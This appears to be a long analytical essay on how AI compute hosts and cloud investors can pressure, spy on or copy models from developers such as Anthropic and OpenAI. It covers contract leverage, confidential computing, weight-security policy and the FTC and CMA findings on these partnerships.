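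Nvidia has reportedly asked for this kind of influence over who uses its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a report that Nvidia told cloud companies they could lease out its GPUs only to customers it had approved. Nvidia denied having paused the initiative. The report shows that a supplier of scarce machines may want something other than a higher price, though it concerns a chip supplier and its cloud partners, not a host telling a developer how to deploy a model.

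### What it costs to carry out a threat

In the starting example, a permanent break would cost each company $0.5 billion a month, because the owner would re-let the cluster for $2 billion instead of $2.5 billion and the developer would keep $1 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The losses would be much larger during the transition. If the owner takes two months to install a new tenant and collects nothing in that time, it earns $20 billion over the first year instead of $30 billion. If the developer also needs two months to move, it keeps $10 billion instead of $18 billion. The owner therefore loses $10 billion and the developer $8 billion, before counting customers who leave the developer for good.

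A threat to cut the developer off is therefore more believable from an owner with other customers waiting to rent the hardware. SpaceX told the SEC, in a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that either it or Anthropic could use its right to leave the agreement "without adverse contractual consequences". But SpaceX relies on Anthropic's rent far more than Google or Amazon does. Google and Amazon are also major investors in Anthropic, so cutting it off would damage their own investment.

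Some owners have arranged a fallback in case they lose a tenant. Nvidia has agreed that until 2032 it will buy any capacity CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, in a deal that CoreWeave valued at $6.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). This should make losing a tenant less risky for CoreWeave. The protection is limited, though, because the deal averages about $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI are worth up to $22.4 billion in total.

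A provider that switched off one AI developer to raise the rent would also damage its reputation with other tenants, and the next developer would ask for longer notice, a lower price or both. This matters most to a provider still looking for large tenants, such as SpaceX. It matters less when the provider can present the developer it cut off as a special case. When AWS dropped Parler in 2021, for example, a bank using AWS had little reason to expect the same treatment. And reputation gives almost no protection against a private demand that the developer accepts and never mentions.

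Lawsuits deter providers more under some contracts than others. AWS's standard terms exclude compensation for customers' lost profits and limit most claims to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also excludes lost revenue, except in cases of "willful misconduct". That exception may be narrow, because New York law governs the contract. In *Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes* (1994), the state's highest court held that a company that deliberately broke a contract for its own economic benefit had not committed a "willful act" under a comparable clause. Still, a provider that turned off OpenAI's machines to force a higher rent couldn't be confident of winning in court, and the damages might be enormous if it lost.

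A court might also order the provider to turn the machines back on. A developer would have a better case than Parler did if it had kept to the contract and could show that no one else had enough accelerators, since compensation would not then let it replace the machines. The developer would probably still be offline for days. Parler waited ten days for a decision, and Nayara got its services back two days after the court's notice.

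Debt restrains many neoclouds more than any of this, because they need the rent to repay their lenders. One CoreWeave borrowing document, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, lists a March 2025 contract with OpenAI among its defined terms, which suggests the lenders were counting on that contract in particular. A provider with such debts can't easily leave a cluster empty for two months to put pressure on a developer.

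This pressure grows if machines become easier to get. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little immediate risk for the large cloud companies. He thought firms focused on computing, known as neoclouds, would be more exposed because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors' worries about how much these companies are borrowing. In a glut, a developer renting from an indebted neocloud is more likely to demand lower rent than to face a demand for higher rent.

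Heavy debt creates another danger for the developer. A provider that runs out of money may fail to pay for electricity or repairs, or its lenders may take the chips. OpenAI can terminate its contract if CoreWeave becomes insolvent, but that right is of little use if OpenAI still needs the machines.

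## Can the hardware's owner read, copy or change the model?

With ordinary cloud security, the owner of the machines can probably copy a model's weights and read the requests it answers. Changing the model's behaviour without anyone noticing would be harder. Contracts generally forbid all of this, and protections built into recent chips can keep out most of the owner's staff. But the owner can also open the servers and attach equipment inside, and neither Intel nor AMD designs its protection to withstand that.

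### Why the model has to be decrypted

Cloud companies routinely encrypt data in storage, so that a stolen disk is useless, and in transit, so that nobody can read it on the network. But the machine normally has to decrypt the data to use it. To produce a token, an accelerator multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights, and if ordinary encryption had scrambled those numbers, the result would be meaningless.

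Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted data, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes it as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights, the prompt, the key-value cache and the answer are therefore readable in the machine's memory while the model runs.

The host's administrators can usually access that memory. The provider controls the hypervisor, the program that divides a shared computer among customers. *Security Model*, by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, warns that without extra protection an infrastructure provider "can read anything in host memory". Administrators can also shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines from a control panel.

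A provider can restrict what its own staff can access. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its cloud machines, so that no Amazon operator can get into a customer's machine. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design. This protects customers well against a curious technician, but less well against Amazon as a company, which could change the system.

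### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from a host whose administrators are hostile. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that works roughly like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted copy at the host's site. The key stays in a key management service, which releases it only under rules the developer has set.
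2. The host starts a protected area, called an enclave, on the processor. The hardware isolates the enclave's memory from the hypervisor and the operating system, and turns off the debugging tools that could expose its contents.
3. The hardware measures the enclave's software by computing a short code from it. Changing even one line of the software would produce a different code.
4. The hardware signs a document containing this measurement and a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the enclave can open. Producing this signed proof is called attestation.
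5. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one the developer approved. If they match, it encrypts the weights' key for that enclave and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator over an encrypted connection. The accelerator, which can produce an attestation of its own, keeps them in memory that the host can't read.

If an administrator adds a line of code to the inference program to save every prompt to disk, the measurement no longer matches the expected value. The key service then doesn't release the key, so the host can't decrypt the weights.

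Customers can protect their prompts in the same way, by checking the attestation and then encrypting each prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The developer's ordinary servers would then be unable to read the prompts either, so any safety filter that needs to read them would also have to run inside an enclave.

The security of the weights depends heavily on where the key service runs. Using the host's own key service is most convenient, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the host could then bypass the rules and decrypt the weights itself. An intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could also decrypt them by editing one access rule. Running the key service on the developer's own machines avoids these risks, but the developer then has to build and defend it.

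The developer also needs to know that the approved software is harmless. If the host compiles the program, it could add code that isn't in the source the developer read. One solution is for both companies to compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical. The developer must also withdraw its approval from old versions with known flaws, or the host could run one and receive the key.

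### Which chips support it?

Nvidia has built confidential computing into its data centre GPUs since the H100. Its newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one chip. Google Cloud offers H100 machines with confidential computing, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). Cohere sells a service based on confidential computing, and its *Confidential Computing Primer* says a separate Intel service checks the attestations.

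With Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, a developer usually has to trust one company for the chip, the server and the cloud. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, uses TPUs and enclaves to keep users' data from Google's staff. But it serves Google's own products, so it doesn't show that a developer renting TPUs could block Google's access. For Trainium, Amazon relies on the Nitro System. Claude depends heavily on both chip families, so Nvidia's progress applies to only part of the hardware Claude runs on.

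All the GPUs at Colossus 1 belong to generations that support confidential computing. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has announced using it there. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is "researching and building" the technology, and gives the security of its model weights as one of the main reasons.

### How much does it slow the model down?

The slowdown from confidential computing is small if engineers configure the software well. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a throughput loss of 4% to 8% on H100s, and the loss shrank as batches and prompts grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200.

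The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Workload on Nvidia B200 GPUs | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Four GPUs, tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software in an unfavourable mode | 35% to 39% |
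| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Encryption slows communication but hardly affects the speed of the arithmetic. It adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives the GPU a task. In one test, producing a token took 181 tasks, and sending them one by one made each step take 2.4 times as long as it did without encryption. When the researchers recorded the whole sequence in advance and sent it as a single task, the slowdown fell to 4%. The delay from encrypting traffic between GPUs is harder to avoid, and training involves a lot of that traffic.

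These results may make the technology look better than it is. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in it, and they tested only one server. They didn't measure traffic between servers or the separation of prefill and decode, both common in large services, and they expect confidential computing to be harder in those setups. Nvidia's tools for finding slow code also don't work in protected mode, so engineers have to do some of their tuning outside it.

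A slowdown of 1% to 3% would waste roughly $370 million to $1.1 billion of the $37 billion that Anthropic will owe SpaceX each year.

### What can someone with physical access do?

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published an attack called TEE.fail. As SecurityWeek explains, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory, recorded the traffic and recovered secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves. The equipment cost less than $1,000.

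Some of the recovered keys sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can forge the proof in step 4, so a developer could receive a valid-looking attestation and release its weights to a machine with no protection. The method also defeats the checks for Nvidia's GPUs, because those checks depend partly on the processor's attestation.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix, because physical attacks are outside what its technology is designed to stop. Intel (2025) takes the same position. This is reasonable for a bank worried about remote hackers, who can't open the server, but much less reassuring for a developer worried about the server's owner.

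Confidential computing is still worthwhile against an owner. Without it, one administrator at a keyboard might be able to access the model. Confidential computing means someone has to enter the building, take a machine out of service and fit equipment to it, which requires more people and leaves more evidence. A developer can make this harder with its own guards, cameras and server seals, but the owner has to agree to them.

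RAND, an American research institute, has defined five security levels for protecting model weights. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to defend against highly sophisticated attackers, including states. According to Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels when it is available. RAND also wants the enclaves at these levels to resist physical attacks, but TEE.fail shows that Intel's and AMD's current processors don't meet this standard.

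### Do developers treat their hosts as a threat?

Anthropic's published ASL-3 standard covers theft by criminals, activists and corporate spies. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Anthropic introduced this exclusion in a May 2025 revision. Before then, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

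In November 2025, a public dispute arose over whether a cloud company's employees count as insiders. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that an executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a team with almost unlimited physical access to extract Claude's weights. Anthropic had promised to resist corporate spies, and Habryka thought "insiders" naturally meant Anthropic's own staff.

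Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that ASL-3 protections applied to every cloud site. A colleague said the scenario was outside the policy's scope, and doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Others in the discussion pointed out that the same companies run clouds for top-secret government work, so they should be good at controlling their own staff.

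Habryka estimated that this reading of "insider" covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. The colleague replied that far fewer people at the cloud companies had authorised access to the weights. That doesn't really answer the objection, because Habryka was counting people who could get to the machines, with or without permission. Anthropic's replies make clear that, under either reading of "insider", the standard doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping a host whose own management orders the theft of the weights.

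Most of the ten security measures in the February report are better suited to stopping attackers other than the host. For example, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to weights and limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that copying terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice. A host could bypass both measures by copying the data from memory and carrying it out of the building.

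Anthropic has since acknowledged that using more suppliers adds to the risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's later report, lists new computing capacity at providers of "uneven security maturity" among the reasons weights are becoming harder to protect. Anthropic also said that no leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks.

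Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach roughly RAND's security level 4 for models with more dangerous abilities, such as those that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching that level alone. For models that could automate AI research, the policy says that companies bound by a credible common safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their model weights. Under such a regime, Anthropic could trust Google to host its models even though the two companies compete.

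In May 2024, OpenAI called for accelerators that would keep a model's weights encrypted until they reached an approved GPU, which would prove its identity through attestation. For customers who run Gemini in their own buildings, Google has addressed the risk with confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia said in April 2025 would protect both the customers' prompts and Google's model. If Google runs Gemini on the GPUs it rents from SpaceX, there is a similar risk that the hardware's owner could read or copy the model.

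### Copying, reading and altering compared

The table assumes that the host's management has decided to act and that the machines don't use confidential computing. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Act | Difficulty | Chance of detection | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Moderate, and one success is enough | Low during the copying, higher once the host uses the copy | Catching up with a rival |
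| Reading customers' prompts | Low on a managed model platform, moderate on rented machines | Low if the host only reads | Business secrets, or interest in a particular person |
| Altering the model's behaviour | Low for a crude change, high for one that is both useful and hidden | High for a broad change, low for a narrow one | Sabotage or political influence |

A copy of the weights would be most valuable to a host that is behind in AI development. The host could study the model, run it without safety filters or train its own model on the answers. But it couldn't sell the copy openly, and any product built on it might resemble the original closely enough to raise suspicion. The engineers who worked on it would also know where it came from. The advantage would fade within months as the developer released better models, while the lawsuits and the loss of other customers' trust could last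 for years.

Habryka guessed that there was about a 6% chance that Google, Amazon or Microsoft would consider it worth trying to steal a model's weights within a year, and compared the likely scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The comparison is useful because Volkswagen was also a large company with a great deal to lose. The temptation to steal weights may also be growing, because developers are getting better at blocking distillation, in which a rival imitates a model by training on its answers.

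A cloud company can read prompts most easily where it already handles them. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon would have to violate its published rules to misuse prompts, but it wouldn't have to hack into anything. On machines it rents out, the cloud company would have to extract conversations from the memory of many chips that serve many users at once. It might not know whose conversations they were, because account names may never reach those machines, though people often reveal who they are in the text.

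Neither the developer nor the customer could observe passive reading, so the main deterrent is the risk to the host's other business. If Amazon's customers learned that it read prompts to gain an advantage, they might reasonably worry that it read their databases too.

A host could run a cheaper model in place of the real one, change the stored weights, or edit the text on its way in or out. Developers can check for these changes by comparing the stored weights with a known fingerprint and by sending test questions to every site. They have to compare the answers statistically, because the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips.

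Anthropic took weeks to trace the errors caused by its own faults in August and September 2025, even though nobody was trying to hide them. A change confined to one topic or a few users would be harder to find. A developer could in principle demand a mathematical proof that a particular model produced each answer, but MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Attestation adds much less overhead, but it is only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it.

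Few hosts have much to gain from secretly changing a model. A host that wanted to hurt a rival could more safely slow the rival's service and blame a fault. Political influence is a more plausible motive, because small changes to a model's answers on certain questions could reach millions of people. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counted both the theft of weights and their malicious modification as "critical safety incidents".

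### What can a rival learn from load and power use?

A provider can learn a good deal about a developer without reading any of its data. It can see usage records, how much power the chips draw, and how much traffic enters and leaves the site. Confidential computing hides very little of this. It turns off the detailed performance counters inside the chip, but Asad and Grunseid found that it barely changes energy use, which the provider can still measure at the electricity meter.

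In a large training run, all the chips work in step, so the site's power use stays high day and night, with sudden dips when they pause together. Inference uses more power during customers' working hours and less at night and at weekends. These patterns fit Heim and colleagues' judgement that training and inference can probably be told apart from usage records.

Estimating the amount of computing takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average. The total is:

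100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

The provider knows every number except the 40%. If it can narrow that to between 30% and 50%, it can calculate that the run used between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations. A competitor could use that range to tell whether a much larger model is on the way, though not how good it will be. Developers usually keep such figures secret.

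Inference records are also commercially useful. Steady growth in the daytime peak suggests growing sales, and a jump after a product launch indicates how well it went. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that network traffic can reveal even the topic of a chatbot conversation, through the size and timing of encrypted packets. Developers can disguise the pattern by adding random padding.

On a managed platform, the cloud company also knows which businesses use the model and how much they spend. A rival's sales team could use that information more easily than a copy of the weights. Some cloud companies receive further information by agreement, as investors in the developer.

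If a developer uses several providers, none of them sees all of its usage. A quiet week at Colossus 1 might mean only that Anthropic had moved requests to Google. A developer can also run research jobs during idle hours, which flattens the daily usage pattern and makes better use of chips it has already paid for. Its plans for growth are harder to hide, because it has to tell a provider how much extra capacity it wants and when.

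## What control do cloud companies gain as investors, resellers and rivals?

A cloud company that invests in a developer can gain the right to use its models, see its financial records and hear about major decisions in advance. One that resells the models holds the customers' accounts, so it can see who is buying and promote a competing product to them. Owning the machines alone gives a company none of these powers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in developers, host and resell their models, and compete with them, so it takes some work to tell which role a particular power comes from.

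### What the FTC found in the contracts

Much of what outsiders know about these agreements comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions even when it isn't pursuing a case against them. In January 2024 it sent these orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet. The companies supplied documents and answers until that September. The FTC published the results a year after the orders, in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

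The study covers three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. To protect trade secrets, the staff usually wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, without saying which. Because only one of the three is with OpenAI, any finding about "multiple" partnerships must apply to at least one of Anthropic's.

| Publicly reported by January 2025 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
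|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | $2.55 billion |
| Developer's promised cloud spending | "Billions" | At least $4 billion | At least $3 billion |

The second row shows what the staff call circular spending, in which the developer spends much of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion, the developer spends all of it on the company's machines, and each dollar of service costs 60 cents to provide. The cloud company has paid $2.4 billion for $4 billion worth of shares. The cloud company also takes less risk than an ordinary investor. One company noted internally that it could resell the machines' capacity or use it itself if its partner couldn't pay.

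The documents suggest that several companies saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, and one listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that the two were separate decisions.

Cloud companies also receive a share of the developers' revenue. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, this includes revenue from the developers' own APIs, so the investor earns money even when a customer avoids its cloud. Microsoft also had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Some of the companies recognised that a cloud company might eventually buy its partner outright.

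The cloud companies' formal influence over the developers' decisions varied. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer and gave the company advance notice of important decisions. The staff caution that the companies used these rights to different extents. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

Exclusivity terms affect deployment more directly. Multiple partnerships limited how the developer could share the partnership's benefits with other cloud companies. In at least one, the developer had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as up to date as those on its own API, so it couldn't release a new model itself and supply the cloud company later. Under such a clause, a developer would need the cloud company's agreement to offer a risky model only on its own API at first, where it can watch for misuse.

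An investor can also learn far more than a host could infer from power use and network traffic. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends and news about its partner's customers, and one described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for planning data centres. Some partnerships let engineers from one company work inside the other. Another cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The partnership allowed this, although developers usually try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

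The staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code, and in some cases the right to sell products based on it. At least one of Anthropic's investors therefore had some such access in 2024, though the published version doesn't show which investor or how much access it had. One cloud company called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models could compete.

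### Holyoak's objections

The last part of the study lists possible effects to watch: less computing capacity for other developers, higher costs of switching cloud companies, and the use of a partner's secrets to compete with that partner. The staff didn't assess whether any of these had happened or whether the agreements were illegal.

Two of the FTC's five commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, disagreed with that part. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2025), which Ferguson joined, supports publishing the study because it gave outsiders a more detailed picture of the partnerships than they had before. Holyoak said the study left "no doubt" about the cloud companies' significant role in shaping AI products. But she dissented from the section on possible effects and urged the FTC to be careful because its decisions change how companies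 behave. She didn't rebut the effects one by one, and referred readers to concerns that Ferguson set out separately. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman a few days later.

Holyoak also asked whether contracts between cloud companies and developers contain terms or design requirements that restrict the output of consumer products. She was concerned about censorship of conservative views, but the question matters whatever the host's politics. The staff had not studied it. Their study mainly covered money, technology and competition, so it can't show whether a host has ever used a contract to influence a model's answers.

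### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI had to move its software to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built for OpenAI alone. Exclusivity meant that OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft supplied machines. According to a press report cited by FTC staff, OpenAI's leaders were complaining by October 2024 that Microsoft was too slow.

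On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

By Monday morning, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Nadella told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", along with the people, the computing capacity and the data. Altman returned as chief executive within days, with a largely new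 board.

Microsoft couldn't vote on Altman's dismissal, but it could make the board's decision very damaging to OpenAI. Its machines were only part of the reason. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, without which its new team would have had to start again. It still needed OpenAI's employees, because without them it would have had the current models but few of the people who could make the next ones. The employees had their own reasons to threaten to leave, including loyalty to Altman and a planned sale of their shares, and Microsoft's offer made the threat believable by giving them somewhere to go.

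Afterwards, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, when competition authorities were examining the partnership, but continued to receive information from OpenAI.

The two companies have loosened the agreement since then. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up exclusive hosting in return for a right of first refusal, which let it offer new capacity before OpenAI went elsewhere. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. The nonprofit kept control of the new for-profit company, and Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion (Mohamed, 2025, *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership*).

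Microsoft still had strong rights over how OpenAI could sell its models. Microsoft's exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's API would last until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. API products that OpenAI developed with other companies also had to stay on Azure, according to Windows Central. OpenAI announced that it could sell API access to US national security customers on any cloud and release open-weight models that met certain criteria, both of which a developer would normally be free to do anyway.

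The agreement also limited Microsoft. Microsoft could now pursue AGI without OpenAI, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before the panel's confirmation, its models were subject to a computing cap. The cap was well above the computing used to train any leading model of the time, so it probably had little immediate effect.

In April 2026 the companies removed most of the remaining exclusivity, as Microsoft (2026) announced:

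| | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell its API | Azure only, with exceptions | Any cloud |
| New products | No general rule announced | First on Azure, unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until AGI | The same share until 2030, up to a total limit |
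| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of some revenue | None |

OpenAI had already made agreements with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*), so the amendment partly recognised what was already happening. In return, OpenAI, which pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI (Ars Technica, 2026, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*).

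Microsoft's income from OpenAI has held up well despite the loss of exclusivity. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to September 2026, or about 11%. Microsoft can no longer stop OpenAI from using other clouds, but its licence lets it offer OpenAI's models until 2032, even if OpenAI moves all its computing elsewhere.

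### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither stake carries voting rights. At the offer price, the two stakes were worth about $308 billion, roughly $257 billion more than Amazon and Google had paid.

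Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how the voting works. Each class of share has different rights:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic | Elects most of the board |

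Amazon and Google therefore couldn't replace Anthropic's management even if they acted together and bought many more shares of the same kind. Shares they sold to an unconnected buyer would generally become Class A and gain votes, but the founders would still have a majority of votes on most questions, and the trust would still choose most directors.

Both companies also have contracts that limit how much of Anthropic they own. Amazon holds notes, a form of loan, that it can convert into shares only while its stake is no more than 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit for the share sale. Converting all the notes would raise its stake to 23.6%. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of additional shares alongside the public sale. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if the purchase took Google above an agreed threshold, part of the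 money would become a note instead.

An investor without votes can still attach conditions to its money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and that some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. The revenue and capacity targets are confidential. A company that needs the next payment has a reason to favour products that sell quickly, or to keep using its investor's machines. The pressure on Anthropic is probably weaker now, since its public share sale was due to raise $81.3 billion.

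Several of Anthropic's other suppliers bought non-voting shares in the same private sale as Google. They included Microsoft and the chip companies Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Anthropic's investors now include companies at nearly every stage of producing the computing it uses. They gain if Anthropic does well, but most also sell to its competitors.

Amazon and Google have less hold over Anthropic than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. Neither hosts Anthropic exclusively, so Anthropic could move work from one to the other. Neither is publicly known to have a licence as broad as Microsoft's, though the agreements are heavily redacted and the FTC found that at least one of the two companies had access to some core technology.

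### Why the UK declined to investigate

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships and decided that it couldn't investigate any of them as mergers. Under British law, it can investigate a deal that gives one company at least "material influence" over another's policy, which can happen without a majority of votes. The deal must also be large enough, measured by the target's UK sales or the companies' combined share of a market.

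In September 2024, the CMA found that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small to qualify for merger review, because Anthropic's UK sales didn't exceed £70 million and the two companies didn't together have 25% of any relevant market. Two months later, it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

Microsoft's case took more than a year. The CMA thought Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so it examined whether that influence had grown into actual control of OpenAI's commercial policy. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had not gained such control, partly because OpenAI had become less dependent on Microsoft for computing after the changes that January. It added that the partnership might still raise competition concerns. The European Commission had also decided in 2024 that Microsoft hadn't acquired control of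 OpenAI.

In its Microsoft decision, the CMA treated the supply of computing as a possible source of control, alongside shares and board seats. By that reasoning, a company could come to control a developer largely by being its only supplier of computing. OpenAI has since added several large suppliers, so the argument that Microsoft controls it is weaker now than when the CMA rejected it.

The CMA's decisions on Anthropic fit the current facts less well. Anthropic is now far too large to avoid review on the grounds of size, and Google has invested about $33 billion in it, up from the $2.55 billion reported when the CMA examined the partnership. The CMA would still need a new deal or a real change in influence before it could act, and non-voting shares make such a change harder to show. None of its decisions addressed whether the partnerships were harmful.

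Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, said in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, Lichtenberg reports. Anthropic tells investors that the conflicts are hard to predict or prevent, and that the cloud companies may also favour other developers they have invested in.

### Who controls a model on a managed platform?

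Amazon Bedrock and similar managed platforms from Microsoft and Google let customers choose among models from several developers, according to FTC staff. DoorDash, a food delivery company, used Bedrock to build a voice assistant.

Amazon holds a copy of the weights, runs the model and handles the prompts on Bedrock, while Anthropic does all three itself on Claude Platform on AWS.

On a managed platform, the developer and the cloud company both set usage rules, and both may add filters. Microsoft, for example, advertises "the same models as OpenAI" with Microsoft's content filtering. Two customers can send the same prompt to the same model, under the same developer policy, and get different results because one platform's filter blocks the prompt. A developer that discovers misuse on its own API can close the account itself, but on Bedrock it has to ask Amazon to suspend the customer.

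The cloud company can stop offering a model, and customers then have to find it elsewhere. The developer can refuse to supply the next version, unless it has agreed to a parity clause of the kind the FTC staff found. Withdrawing a version that is already running is harder, because the copy is in the cloud company's accounts. The developer has to rely on its contract, and would have to go to court if the cloud company refused to delete the copy.

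A dispute of this kind would hurt both sides. Cloud marketplaces brought in about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 47% in 2025 and 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The marketplaces bill the customers, keep a fee and pass on the rest. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and the fee as a selling cost. The 44% therefore somewhat overstates the income Anthropic would lose. A cloud company that dropped Claude would also lose some customers to the other two clouds that offer it.

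Steering customers towards another model is easier than removing Claude and much harder to prove. A cloud company could list its own model first in a menu, discount it or have sales staff recommend it. The FTC staff listed such steering among the questions they had left open. Anthropic acknowledges that the cloud companies can see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms, which would help them undercut it.

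Owning shares in the developer only slightly reduces a cloud company's incentive to steer customers to its own models. If Amazon persuades some large customers to use its Nova models and Anthropic loses $10 million in profit as a result, Amazon's 14.6% share of that loss is $1.46 million. Amazon still gains if its extra earnings from Nova exceed $1.46 million after subtracting the fees and other income it would have received from Claude. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon have little effect on this incentive because they don't depend on Anthropic's sales.

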